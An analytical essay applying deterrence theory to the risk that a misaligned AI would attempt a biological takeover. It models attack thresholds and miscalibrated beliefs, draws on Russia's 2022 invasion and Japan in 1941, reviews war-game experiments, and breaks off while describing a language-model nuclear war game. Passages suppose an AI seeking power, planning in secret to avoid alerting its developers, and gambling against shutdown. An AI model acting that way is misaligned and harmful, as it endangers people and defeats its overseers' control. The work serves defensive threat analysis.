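# Miscalibrated AI beliefs about biological defences and the failure of deterrence

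## How deterrence depends on what the attacker believes

Deterrence is the attempt to persuade a would-be attacker that it will do worse by attacking than by holding back. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder divided it into two kinds in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that far exceeds anything the attacker could gain, while deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a journal article on denial strategies, still uses his distinction.

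Denial is the more common of the two in everyday life. In the book review *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan compares it to fitting a car with anti-theft devices or leaving nothing valuable inside. A thief who expects to get nothing tries another car.

Against disease, denial takes the form of hardening: measures that make a population harder to harm, such as respirators, cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and medical countermeasures like vaccines and drugs. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who contributed an essay to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), lists what a government would need before such a defence could credibly deter anyone. It would need surveillance that identifies a threat quickly, a public health system that can sustain a long emergency, a drug industry that can adapt its products to the threat, coordination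 at every level of government, and a public willing to go along. COVID-19, in her view, showed that the United States lacked these. (She also counts massive retaliation as part of denial, which makes her sense of the word broader than Snyder's.)

Some AI researchers worry that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could try to take over by using disease against the people who could otherwise stop it. Stronger biological defences would make such an attack less likely to succeed, but whether they deterred the AI would depend on its own estimate of its chances. An AI that underestimated the defences might launch an attack that failed but still killed people.

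Nobody appears to have measured what any AI system believes about biodefences. Conclusions about AI and biodefence therefore rest on analogy from deterrence theory, a good deal of evidence about people, and some evidence about AI systems in other settings.

### The attack threshold

Schaub (2009) sets out the usual model of the attacker's choice in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*. The adversary weights the possible outcomes of defying the deterrer and of complying by their probability, then chooses the option with the higher expected value. A denial threat reduces the gain the adversary expects from defiance, and a punishment threat increases the loss it expects.

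Three payoffs turn this into a formula. Let S be what success is worth to the attacker, F what a failed attack is worth to it, and W what it gets by waiting, which here covers every course other than attacking now. Let q be the believed odds, the probability of success that the attacker assigns to the attack. Attacking then has an expected value of qS + (1 − q)F, and the attacker prefers it to waiting when

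qS + (1 − q)F > W.

Collecting the terms in q gives q(S − F) > W − F. Dividing by S − F, which is positive so long as the attacker prefers success to failure, gives

q > q* = (W − F) / (S − F).

The attack threshold q* is the believed chance of success above which attacking looks better to the attacker than waiting. It rises when waiting is more attractive (higher W) or failure is worse (lower F), and falls when the prize is bigger.

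The formula does not include p, the true probability that the attack would succeed. That probability affects the outcome only once an attack has begun. A defender who spends a decade lowering p will save lives in any attack that comes, but will deter nobody until q, the attacker's estimate of that probability, falls as well.

Deterrence also depends on how the attacker values the possible outcomes, which the defender has to guess. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a US think tank, argues for "tailoring" deterrence to each opponent, because opponents differ in how they perceive risk and in what they expect to lose and gain. This is hard to do with a foreign government. It is harder with a misaligned AI, because the defender knows even less about its goals, which by definition are not the ones its developers meant to give it.

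The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built nearly the same model for AI systems in a February 2025 essay, *When Should We Worry About AI Power-Seeking?* He asks when it would be rational for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in problematic and unintended ways, and compares its best rogue option with its best non-rogue one. His "non-rogue satisfaction" corresponds to W and his "failure aversion" to F. He splits S into "ambition", which is how much the AI values the power it would end up with, and "inhibition", which is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. He gives the example of an employee who thinks she has roughly even odds of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money if she has to live on the run to keep it, how much lying and stealing bother her, and how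 much she dreads getting caught. Carlsmith assumes only that an AI gives more weight to likelier outcomes, not that it calculates strict expected values. In a real system, then, q* would probably be a range rather than a single value.

Older writing on AI risk mostly did not need a threshold, because it was about a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily. For such a system, q is close to 1, so it hardly matters how bad failure would be. In an earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith shows how much changes when success is less certain. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is given the task of making a single paperclip and takes over the world to make extra sure that the paperclip exists. Suppose this AI values a successful takeover at 100, not attempting one at 99.9, and failure (shutdown, with the paperclip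 destroyed) at 0. Its threshold is then 0.999, so a one per cent chance of failure is enough to deter it.

In the same post, Carlsmith assumes that the AI's view of its chances is "at least decently well-calibrated", though he adds that one can relax this. A planner is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 30 per cent of the plans it gives a 30 per cent chance succeed. The assumption suits his purpose, since a system that could take over the world would presumably be good at judging plans, but it suits biodefence less well, where the danger at issue comes from a system that wrongly thinks it can win.

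### How closely beliefs follow the defences

Criminologists have long studied the gap between the actual risk of getting caught and the risk people perceive. NSI (2024), a research company, reviewed their work and reports that the two often differ widely, and that perceived risk has the stronger influence on what people do. This evidence is about humans and punishment, so it applies to machines and to deterrence by denial only by analogy.

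Belief tracking, or λ, is the share of a real change in defensive strength that shows up in the attacker's estimate of the odds. If λ is 1, the estimate changes by exactly as much as the defences do, and if λ is 0, it does not respond to the defences at all.

Some invented numbers, purely illustrative, show what λ does. Let S = 100, F = 0 and W = 40, so that q* = 0.40. Before any hardening the attack has true odds of 0.60. The attacker estimates them correctly and would attack. Hardening then cuts the true odds to 0.05, a fall of 0.55, and the share λ of that fall reaches the attacker's estimate:

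q = 0.60 − 0.55λ.

At λ = 0.3, q is 0.435, which is still above the threshold, so the attacker goes ahead. It expects 43.5 from attacking, slightly more than the 40 from waiting. On the true odds the attack is worth 5, so attacking leaves it 35 worse off than waiting. To deter the attack, the defender needs q to fall below 0.40, which requires λ above 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36.

Now suppose the attacker expects its developers to shut it down soon, so W falls to 10. The threshold drops to 0.10, and deterrence needs a λ above 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91. The defences haven't changed, but an attacker with so little to lose has to learn nearly the whole truth about them before it is deterred.

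| Belief tracking (λ) | Believed odds (q) | Waiting worth 40 (q* = 0.40) | Waiting worth 10 (q* = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | attacks | attacks |
| 0.3 | 0.435 | attacks | attacks |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | waits | attacks |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | waits | attacks |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | waits | waits |
| 1 | 0.05 | waits | waits |

Stronger defences can make up for some of the attacker's ignorance. If the hardening had cut the true odds only to 0.30, the attacker with W = 40 would have needed a λ above 0.67 to hold back, compared with 0.36 under the stronger programme. But even with a perfect defence, which cuts the true odds to zero, the attacker needs a λ above one third in the comfortable case and above 0.83 in the desperate one. To deter an attacker with a lower λ, the defender has to improve what the attacker knows or make waiting worth more to it.

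People who think about AI takeover disagree sharply over what waiting would be worth to a misaligned AI. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one reader guesses that such an AI would value the benign alternative at "very close to zero", because its values would hardly overlap with ours. Another argues that the lawful route could pay very well, since an AI could sell its labour, buy what it wants, and avoid the losses and risk of a war that both people and other AIs would have reason to resist. Neither has data, but the dispute matters for hardening because, in the example, it decides whether the defender needs a λ of about a third or about nine tenths. Carlsmith lists both improving an AI's best non-rogue option and lowering its odds of success as ways of controlling it. These help each other, because in the formula every rise in W lowers the λ at which hardening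 begins to deter.

### Three ways deterrence fails

In many failures of deterrence, somebody attacks a strong defence and loses. These failures look alike from outside, but they can have at least three quite different explanations, which require different remedies.

Deterrence can fail because the attacker holds a false belief. The odds of success it believes it has are above its threshold for attacking, but the true odds are below it (q > q* > p), so it would have held back had it known the truth. The attacker with λ = 0.3 is an example. Russia's leaders seem to have made this kind of mistake about Ukraine in 2022.

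Another case is a knowing gamble, in which the attacker accepts poor odds because q* is very low, usually because waiting looks terrible. The textbook case is Japan in 1941, whose government went to war as the least bad of several bad options. In the worked example, the threshold falls below 0.05 once W drops below 5, and attacking then makes sense even to an attacker that knows the hardened defences perfectly. Telling such an attacker more about the defences would not deter it. The defender would have to improve the attacker's alternative to attacking, make failure worse for the attacker, or lower the true odds of success further.

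The remaining explanation is that the attacker does not care about the consequences. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane observe that non-state groups typically lack the rational political and military goals that motivate states, and that some hold apocalyptic visions. They advise restricting what such groups can do, and trying to shape intentions only when dealing with governments. Schaub describes a milder case, in which a leader picks a fight abroad to rally support at home and judges the result mainly by its effect there. If such a leader values even a failed attack more than waiting, then F exceeds W, the threshold falls below zero, and the leader will attack whatever the odds of success. Deterrence would also fail to stop an AI system that did harm through a malfunction, with no plan behind it. The US military concept of deterrence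 that Schaub discusses covers only deliberate decisions, not automatic responses or accidents.

An AI that attacks at terrible odds may have misjudged the defences, or it may have known the odds and gambled anyway. An AI that expects to be shut down soon, for example, might prefer a small chance of success to none. Only the first explanation involves a false belief, but the two are hard to tell apart after the fact. They differ in whether the AI would have called off the attack if someone had shown it the true odds and it had believed them. Judging that requires some record of the odds it believed before the attack and some idea of what it thought waiting was worth.

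Ouagrham-Gormley's main objection to biological denial, in her Nuclear Threat Initiative essay, is that claiming to be ready while the defences are weak can invite states and terrorist groups to develop the weapons. This is a serious point about today's public health systems, but an attacker who sees through the claim and concludes that p is high has judged the odds correctly. Deterrence fails in that case because the defences really are weak. She also objects that rivals may mistake a country's biodefence work for weapons work, which would be a false belief about the defender's intentions rather than its strength. Her answer is to improve detection and response as part of ordinary public health and to put a civilian agency in charge. Advertising defences therefore carries a risk with foreign governments, but whether it would carry a similar risk with an AI system is unknown.

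### Where a false belief comes from

An attacker may misjudge the defences themselves, either because it has not heard of an improvement or because it has heard and does not believe it. λ measures this error. Governments have likewise misjudged each other's biological weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley recounts that the United States began its bioweapons programme in the Second World War partly because it feared a German one. Allied intelligence had reasoned that a country with so many skilled biologists must have such a programme, but Hitler had banned the weapons. The Allies inferred a capability from the presence of the skills needed for it. An attacker could make the opposite mistake and conclude that a country has no defences because it has no visible stockpiles.

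An attacker can also misjudge its own ability. It is overconfident if it believes its odds of success are higher, on average, than they really are, and this can happen even when it knows everything about the other side. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, Iraq's bioweapons programme had about two decades, plenty of money and technical help from many countries, but never produced an effective weapon, largely because it lacked expertise. Its sponsors presumably expected more. There is some direct evidence of overconfidence in AI systems. Researchers asked AI agents to predict their own success and found them overconfident, though on tasks unrelated to biology.

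This error can defeat deterrence even where belief tracking is perfect. Suppose the attacker in the worked example overrates its own skill and starts from believed odds of 0.80 when the true figure is 0.60. Hardening still lowers those believed odds by 0.55λ. With W = 40, the attacker now holds back only if λ is above 0.73, about twice the earlier figure. With W = 10, it attacks whatever the value of λ. Even at λ = 1, when it has registered every improvement in the defences, it believes its odds are 0.25, well above its threshold of 0.10.

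A good calibration score across many tasks is weak reassurance about any single attack, because a well-calibrated attacker can still lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to attempts that will succeed than to those that will fail. Suppose that a planner gives every one of its plans a 30 per cent chance of success, and that 30 per cent of them work. The planner is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which plans will work, so it might be badly wrong about the one aimed at a hardened population.

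Finally, an attacker can be wrong about how bad failure would be. This error doesn't change q, but it distorts the threshold. Suppose an AI assigns failure a value of F = 0, perhaps because it expects nobody to trace the attempt back to it, when in fact its developers would find out and delete it, an outcome it values at −100. With S = 100 and W = 40, it applies a threshold of 0.40, but the correct threshold is (40 + 100)/(100 + 100), or 0.70. If its true odds of success are 0.50 and it knows this, it attacks for an expected value of zero, when it could have had 40 by waiting. Comparing p with q* reveals the mistake only if q* is calculated from the true value of F. A calibration test would not detect it, because the probability the attacker gave was correct.

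## Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022: a war begun on a false estimate of the defender

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, planning to break organised resistance within ten days and then occupy the country to allow annexation by August. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, sets out the plan from captured copies of the orders. The army gave up its attack on Kyiv after about five weeks, and the war went on for years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, estimated that Russian forces had suffered roughly 1.2 million casualties by January 2026, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *CSIS Report* (2026).

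Outsiders rarely get to read an attacker's plans so soon after an attack, but most of this evidence reached them through Ukrainians. Two of the four RUSI authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and the report relies on Ukrainian military data that they could not publish. They ask readers to treat it as testimony, not academic work.

### What Moscow expected

The FSB, the Russian security service that also spies on neighbouring countries, and a small group around President Vladimir Putin did most of the planning. They assumed that Russia would move too fast for other countries to respond, and that pro-Russian Ukrainians would speak up once Ukraine's leaders were gone. They expected control of heating, electricity and money to keep the apathetic majority quiet. They also assumed the Russian army could beat the Ukrainian one.

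Russia's timetable followed from these assumptions. A captured schedule shows that one tank army was due to be mopping up scattered Ukrainian units by the tenth day. Soldiers on the border in autumn 2021 had orders to expect nine months away from barracks, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues infer from this that Moscow expected full control by the summer. *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a paper from the Oxford research centre CCW, infers that Russia aimed to secure Kyiv in two days, based on an article that a Russian state news agency published by accident.

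Russian planners gave little thought to Ukraine's reserves. They estimated that Ukraine could raise 40,000 extra troops, and seem to have based that figure on how quickly they expected to win rather than on any study of how many Ukrainians could fight. Russian units had orders to advance in road columns and drive around resistance. Many soldiers arrived in Ukrainian towns with unloaded weapons.

Part of the estimate came from opinion polls. RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes* describes surveys that the FSB commissioned in Ukraine in February 2022. Only 27 per cent of respondents trusted the presidency and 11 per cent the parliament, and 40 per cent said they would not defend the country. These surveys came too late to have inspired the plan, which the FSB had begun work on the previous July, but the FSB had been collecting such data since 2006. The same surveys contained warnings. They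 found that 68 per cent trusted the army and 51 per cent thought it could repel an invasion, and that opinion in Kyiv differed markedly from opinion in the south and east. According to the article, the polling may well have been accurate. But it measured peacetime opinion, which gave the FSB little indication of how people would react to being attacked.

In an essay of July 2021, Putin claimed that Ukrainians saw Russians as part of a shared civilisation and that the government in Kyiv stood in the way. *An Assessment of the Initial Period of War* (2022) partly attributes the invasion's problems to this essay, presumably because officials were unlikely to contradict a view he had published. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told foreign officials that he commanded the second most powerful army in the world, and his confidence helped persuade the security services that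 their plan would work.

According to RUSI's *Russia’s spy operations have a major weakness* (2023), Russian intelligence officers habitually exaggerated their successes and hid their weaknesses from superiors. For example, they had reported that a network of agents inside Ukraine would actively support an invasion. BBC News' *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* reports RUSI's finding that the head of foreign intelligence asked Putin for a delay to allow more time to prepare, and that Putin refused. The request doesn't show that the intelligence chief thought the invasion would fail.

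Secrecy made matters worse. Even deputy heads of branches in the general staff learned of the invasion only days beforehand. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no sign that anyone independent had tried to find flaws in the plan, which had no fallback.

### What happened

Russia's deception led Ukraine to expect the main attack in Donbas, in the east, and to keep about half its manoeuvre brigades there. As a result, Russian forces outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by twelve to one. In the south, Russian forces took Melitopol and Kherson with little fighting.

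The Russian plan went wrong around Kyiv almost at once. Most Russian units had received their orders about a day before the invasion and lacked fuel, food, ammunition and up-to-date maps. Airborne troops landed at Hostomel airfield, outside the city, and came under heavy artillery fire before a counterattack drove them off. Russian columns jammed the same few roads. Ukraine mobilised reservists and even military cadets, and two artillery brigades did much to stop the advance. Russian commanders could see by the third day that the plan had failed, but they took weeks to regain control of their units and then withdrew.

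### Which errors Moscow made

Russia made all three kinds of mistake described in the previous section. It misjudged Ukraine's defences, overrated its own ability, and misjudged the consequences of failure.

The 40,000 figure is the clearest mistake about the defences. Ukraine had been preparing since 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and war began in Donbas. It had created five new artillery brigades for its ground forces, and its officers had spent months at a time on the front line studying the Russian positions opposite. It also had a large pool of civilians with military experience, because poor pay had caused many soldiers to leave. Those departures would have looked like a weakness to anyone counting only the serving army. Ukraine's defences had improved a great deal and Moscow's estimate had not kept up, so Moscow's belief tracking (λ) was low.

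Other errors would have misled Moscow even if it had known everything about Ukraine. CSIS's *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* blames the failure on poor planning, logistical problems and low combat readiness. Once the war started, Russian commanders tended to assume that an action had succeeded if it had been ordered and carried out. Their aircraft flew without jamming equipment in the opening days because commanders assumed that missile strikes had dealt with Ukraine's air defences. The strikes had hit about 75 per cent of the fixed sites in the first 48 hours but only about 10 per cent of the mobile ones.

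It is harder to establish how bad Moscow thought failure would be, because its planners considered only success. But the Kremlin expected little outside interference. During a Russian build-up in spring 2021, Western governments dismissed the threat because the support units needed for an invasion were missing. Moscow concluded it could bring those units up faster than the West could react. This was roughly right for the first weeks, when Ukraine stopped the Russians mainly with its own weapons. From April, Western supplies kept Ukraine in the fight, and a failed attempt to seize the capital became a long war. The size of this error by Putin's own standards is unknown, because he may not regard 1.2 million casualties as a terrible loss.

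Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society mattered much less than the fact that nobody seems to have asked what would happen if an assumption were wrong. This seems right, because planners who misjudge the defender can still stop the invasion on the third day if they have already considered that they might be wrong.

### Was the estimate unreasonable?

Some outside observers made the same mistake as Moscow. Baltic Sentinel's *What the West Got Wrong About the Russia-Ukraine War* recalls Western forecasts that Kyiv would fall within 72 hours. *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, written in the first days of the war, says that Russia's army was capable of defeating Ukraine's, although it calls the occupation a major gamble. If well-informed outsiders with no stake in the plan agreed with Moscow, Moscow may have judged sensibly and been unlucky.

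Zabrodskyi and colleagues say that the plan could have succeeded if the Russians had carried it out competently, and that it came much closer to success than most people realise. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) stresses how hard it is to predict combat performance. It also points out that the plan ignored Russia's own doctrine and had no single overall commander. Outside analysts had assumed that Russia would fight more or less as it trained, but Moscow did not have that excuse because it knew the plan.

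Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, argue that experts grossly overestimated the Russian army and wrote off Ukrainian resistance, both with remarkable certainty, and that this was not an ordinary forecasting error. The pessimism did damage by restricting military aid to Ukraine before the invasion. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* relays their finding that these analysts had concentrated on the Russian army and that none had done serious research on the Ukrainian one. If so, the agreement between Moscow and its critics is weak evidence that the estimate was reasonable, because both groups had considered only the Russian side.

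A single war can't settle whether anyone was well calibrated. A forecast that gave Russia a 70 per cent chance of a quick win has not been refuted, since such forecasts should fail three times in ten. The outcome is stronger evidence against more extreme confidence. Forecasts made at 95 per cent should fail one time in twenty, so a failure is six times as likely if the true odds were 70 per cent as it is if they were 95. (The numbers are illustrative, as nobody has published a probability that Putin assigned to the plan.) In February 2022 it was defensible to expect Russia to win most of the battles, but not to send an army without a fallback on the assumption that a country of some 40 million people would stop resisting in ten days.

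### Theories of optimism before wars

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey described this kind of mistake in *The Causes of War* (1973), arguing that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. If both expect to do well in a war, neither will accept the terms the other is prepared to offer.

Others asked where such disagreements come from. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), drew on psychology to argue that leaders tend to fit new information into what they already believe. The FSB's surveys could be read this way because they contained evidence both for and against Putin's essay. In a 1983 article on misperception and the causes of war, Jack Levy argued that the misperceptions that matter most are those about the capabilities and intentions of adversaries and third countries. Moscow misjudged both Ukraine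 and the governments that later armed it.

In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), John Mearsheimer argued that deterrence tends to hold when a government expects a long war of attrition, and tends to fail when it thinks it can win quickly and with few losses. In terms of the attack threshold, expecting a long war lowers both the odds of success and its value, because the losses suffered in winning offset some of the gains. A government might therefore be deterred even if it were sure of eventually winning. Moscow's ten-day plan is close to a textbook example of the failure Mearsheimer described.

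### Why rivals do not pool what they know

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found a gap in explanations of this type. Because war is costly, there should nearly always be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting, and he asks what stops them from finding it. Suppose two countries are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain of winning, each expects to net $80 from war, and no division of $100 can give both that much. But they can't both be right, and each has a strong reason to find out who is wrong before fighting.

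Mild optimism doesn't prevent a deal in this example. If both sides put their chances of winning at 60 per cent, each expects $40 from war, so both would do better with an even split. A deal becomes impossible only when their believed chances add up to more than 140 per cent.

Fearon also notices that Blainey's account of optimism is really about irrationality, since Blainey blames moods and nationalism. Fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, each should suspect that the other knows something, and both could gain by comparing notes. A cause of war between rational states therefore has to include whatever prevents them from doing so. (Fearon allows that leaders with the same facts may disagree because war is complicated and people reason imperfectly. He just doesn't count that as a fully rational explanation.)

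His answer is that each side has an incentive to mislead the other. A weak country gains by claiming to be strong, so rivals discount such claims even when they are true. A strong country may hide its capabilities so that the enemy can't prepare for them. Words alone therefore do little to persuade a rival, but an action that a bluffing country would be unlikely to take, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance, can.

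Private information explains only part of what happened in 2022. Ukraine could hardly have shown Russia where it was moving its air defences, because Russia would have bombed them. But some of the evidence of Ukrainian resolve was already in the FSB's own files, and many of the outside experts Moscow might have consulted would have told it that it was right. Cohen and O'Brien recall that Western intelligence agencies publicised their warnings of an invasion partly to deter Russia. The warnings showed that the West knew about the attack, but gave Moscow no reason to think it would fail.

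### Can mutual optimism cause a war between rational states?

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) went further than Fearon, arguing that mutual optimism cannot cause a war if both sides are rational and either can always choose peace.

A dice game illustrates this. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody wins or loses anything. Looking only at her own die, Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob would reason the same way, so if he agrees to play, he must have at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then tie at best, so she should refuse. Once both refuse with a 4, a 5 can only tie or lose, so they refuse with a 5 too. That leaves 6 against 6, a tie that costs both the fee, so two rational players never play, whatever they roll.

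Similarly, a government that finds its rival willing to fight should ask what the rival knows. Fey and Ramsay extend the result to some leaders who process information imperfectly, such as those who take it at face value.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar object that the result depends on assuming one side can impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In the usual model of a crisis, one side makes an offer and the other can accept it or go to war.

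A numerical example shows how uncertainty about an opponent's strength can lead rational states to war. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The country making demands would win with a probability of 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and only it knows which it is. It will therefore settle for 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. Its opponent can guarantee peace by offering 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for itself. If the opponent offers only 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when the other side is weak, but gets a war worth 0.1 to it when the other side is strong. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.4 on average, which is more than the 0.3 from guaranteed peace, so it makes the low offer and accepts a 50 per cent risk of war. It would offer 0.7 only if it thought the chance of facing a strong opponent was above two thirds.

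Slantchev and Tarar describe this as mutual optimism, since war happens only when one side is confident that its opponent is weak and the opponent knows that it is strong. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that only one side in this model has private information. The other side is optimistic that its offer will be accepted, which is not the same as being optimistic about winning. They show that if either side can start a war on its own, war can happen when only one side is optimistic, and sometimes when neither is.

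Much of this argument is about what to call mutual optimism. The 2011 reply is more useful for explaining an attack that needs only one willing party, because it shows that a single optimistic side is enough to create a risk of war. In 2022 Russia aimed to subjugate the Ukrainian state, and Ukraine could have chosen peace only by surrendering, so whether Ukrainians were also optimistic hardly matters for explaining why the invasion began.

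### Japan in 1941: a knowing gamble

Japan's leaders were much less confident when they decided to attack the United States in December 1941 than Russia's leaders were in 2022, though the decision looks like the same mistake on a larger scale. The United States had cut off oil exports to Japan that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan depended on American oil, and its navy would run short within about two years. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned the prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in a longer war. Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without a dangerous operation.

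Waiting was also unattractive because American shipbuilding was shifting the naval balance further against Japan every year. This fits Fearon's explanation of preventive wars, in which a declining power may fight now because it cannot trust a rising one to keep today's bargain after growing stronger. Japan's leaders already expected to lose a long war, so a deal that restored their oil supply had a better chance of stopping them than any figures on American production.

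Japan's leaders also hoped, wrongly, that the United States might accept a negotiated peace after a string of early defeats. Fearon mentions Japan in passing as a case where people allege that a state misjudged its enemy's willingness to fight. On that view, the Japanese judged American capacity well but misjudged American will. The case is mostly a knowing gamble that involved some false belief, and other historical cases are probably just as mixed. Russia's leaders may likewise have felt that Ukraine was slipping away and that waiting would make their position worse. But nothing comparable to the oil embargo was forcing them to act in February 2022, and their plan suggests that they expected to win.

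### What studies of wars leave out

A list of failed invasions cannot show how often overconfidence leads to an attack, because it leaves out leaders who overrated their chances but held back.

The same selection can make leaders look more overconfident than they are. Suppose 100 leaders are each considering an attack that has a 50 per cent chance of success. Half guess that the chance is 30 per cent and half guess 70, so their average guess is right. If they all require a chance above 60 per cent, only the 50 optimists attack, and about 25 of them win. A historian who studied those 50 wars would find that the leaders had put their chances at 70 per cent but won only half the wars. She would conclude that leaders are badly overconfident, although the original 100 were not overconfident on average.

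Chance also plays a large part in whether a particular war breaks out. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) compares explaining why one did to explaining why a coin came up heads. Hindsight makes the invasion harder to explain too, because once everyone knows that Kyiv held, an expert who gave it three days looks foolish and the signs that it would hold seem obvious. Hindsight affects the captured orders and the FSB surveys less than it would affect memoirs or interviews, because officials produced them before they knew the result. Experiments in which people or language models play through a crisis also partly avoid the selection problem, because they include players who decided not to attack.

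### What carries over to an AI attacker

Moscow's misjudgement arose partly because subordinates with careers to protect were afraid to report bad news. A single AI system making its own assessment has no such subordinates, but it could still be falsely confident for other reasons. For example, the Russians had a habit of counting an order as a success once it had been carried out, and an AI agent could make the same mistake about its own work.

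Bargaining theory applies less well to a misaligned AI. Fearon's puzzle arises because two governments know they are in a dispute and can talk to each other. An AI hiding its intentions couldn't ask how strong the defences were in order to negotiate, because asking might reveal those intentions. Its developers wouldn't know there was anyone to bargain with. The one-sided version, in which a single optimistic party can start a conflict, fits better than mutual optimism.

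The effect of secrecy probably carries over to an AI. Russia told so few people its plan that hardly anyone could find the faults in it, and the troops who had to carry it out were unprepared. An AI planning an attack would have at least as strong a reason for secrecy. It could not easily rehearse, or ask knowledgeable people to criticise the plan, without alerting its targets. Its estimate of the defender might therefore go untested until it attacked.

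It would also face the problem that defeated the FSB's surveys, which is that part of a defence forms only after an attack begins. Ukraine's new battalions near Kyiv did not exist on 23 February. Much of the response to an epidemic also consists of what governments, companies and ordinary people do once they know they are in danger. An attacker that counted only the defences already in place could underrate the full response, even if its count was correct and nobody had hidden anything from it. The COVID-19 pandemic is a reason not to rely too much on this argument, because some governments responded worse than their peacetime preparations had suggested.

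The selection effect matters for AI too. If many AI systems, or one system on many occasions, judged their chances of success with some random error, the attacks would tend to come from overestimates, as they did among the 100 leaders. Researchers can at least begin to measure how large those errors are likely to be.

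## Crisis war games played by people and by language models

In a war game, people or computer programs play the leaders in an invented crisis. A researcher can record every choice, including the choice to hold back, and put different players in the same situation. If overconfidence leads to attacks, the players who expect to do best should attack more often than others in the same crisis.

### Confident people and unprovoked attacks

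*Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), by the political scientist Dominic Johnson and his colleagues, describes an experiment in which 200 volunteers played a war game. Each player led a fictional country in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds and played against an opponent over a computer network. Before the game, the players predicted how they would rank among the 200.

Players who launched unprovoked attacks had predicted, on average, that they would finish 60th out of 200, while those who avoided war had predicted 75th. The average place is about 100th, so both groups overestimated themselves, the attackers more so. The players with the highest expectations also tended to finish lowest.

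The predictions came first, so the attacks can't have caused the confidence. Something else could have caused both, though. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often, and a competitive person of either sex might both expect to do well and enjoy starting fights. Nor do the low finishes prove that the confident players lacked skill, because fighting is expensive and they did more of it. (Overconfidence may even pay in some conditions. *Fortune Favours the Bold* reports that it had advantages in a computer model of war.)

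A predicted rank is also only a rough guide to the believed odds (q), because it measures how good players thought they were compared with everyone else, not how likely they thought a particular attack was to work. And the players were volunteers with little at stake, who may simply have wanted to win a game.

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) tried to deal with that last problem in a follow-up, *Dead Certain*. They asked 130 men at a Californian university what they would do as US president about a hijacked airliner, a resurgent Taliban and a possible coup in Latin America. The men could concede, negotiate or attack, and were told that there was no right answer. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely their chosen policy was to succeed. Men who chose more aggressive policies were more confident in them, but the link was weak, with a correlation of 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match.

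Politics accounted for part of the correlation between confidence and aggression. Republicans were both more confident and more aggressive than Democrats, and the correlation was close to zero within each party (0.04 and 0.05), though it was 0.33 among independents. Confidence still predicted aggression after the researchers controlled for how conservative each man was, but only marginally after they controlled for party. General optimism about life did not predict aggression.

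This experiment measured confidence but could not measure overconfidence, because an invented crisis has no true odds of success to compare it with. A group of perfectly calibrated people could produce the same pattern. If a failed attack is worse than a failed negotiation, the attack threshold (q*) is higher, so sensible people will attack only when they feel fairly sure of success. Johnson and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it, partly because Republicans tended to be more confident than Democrats even when both chose the same policy. None of those differences was statistically significant. Together, the two experiments give decent evidence that people who expect to succeed are readier to attack, but only the 2006 game shows that their expectations were too high. The experiments do not establish the much broader claim, made in a 2023 commentary on the Ukraine war from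 RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, that states systematically overestimate their power.

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne ran a war game at King's College London in which every player was a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself.

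The players led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. On each turn a player picked from 30 options, adapted from an "escalation ladder" that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Each option had a score, but the models saw only its description. Complete surrender scored −95, and pulling all forces back to their starting positions scored 0. All-out conventional war scored 100, a tactical nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and full nuclear war 1,000.

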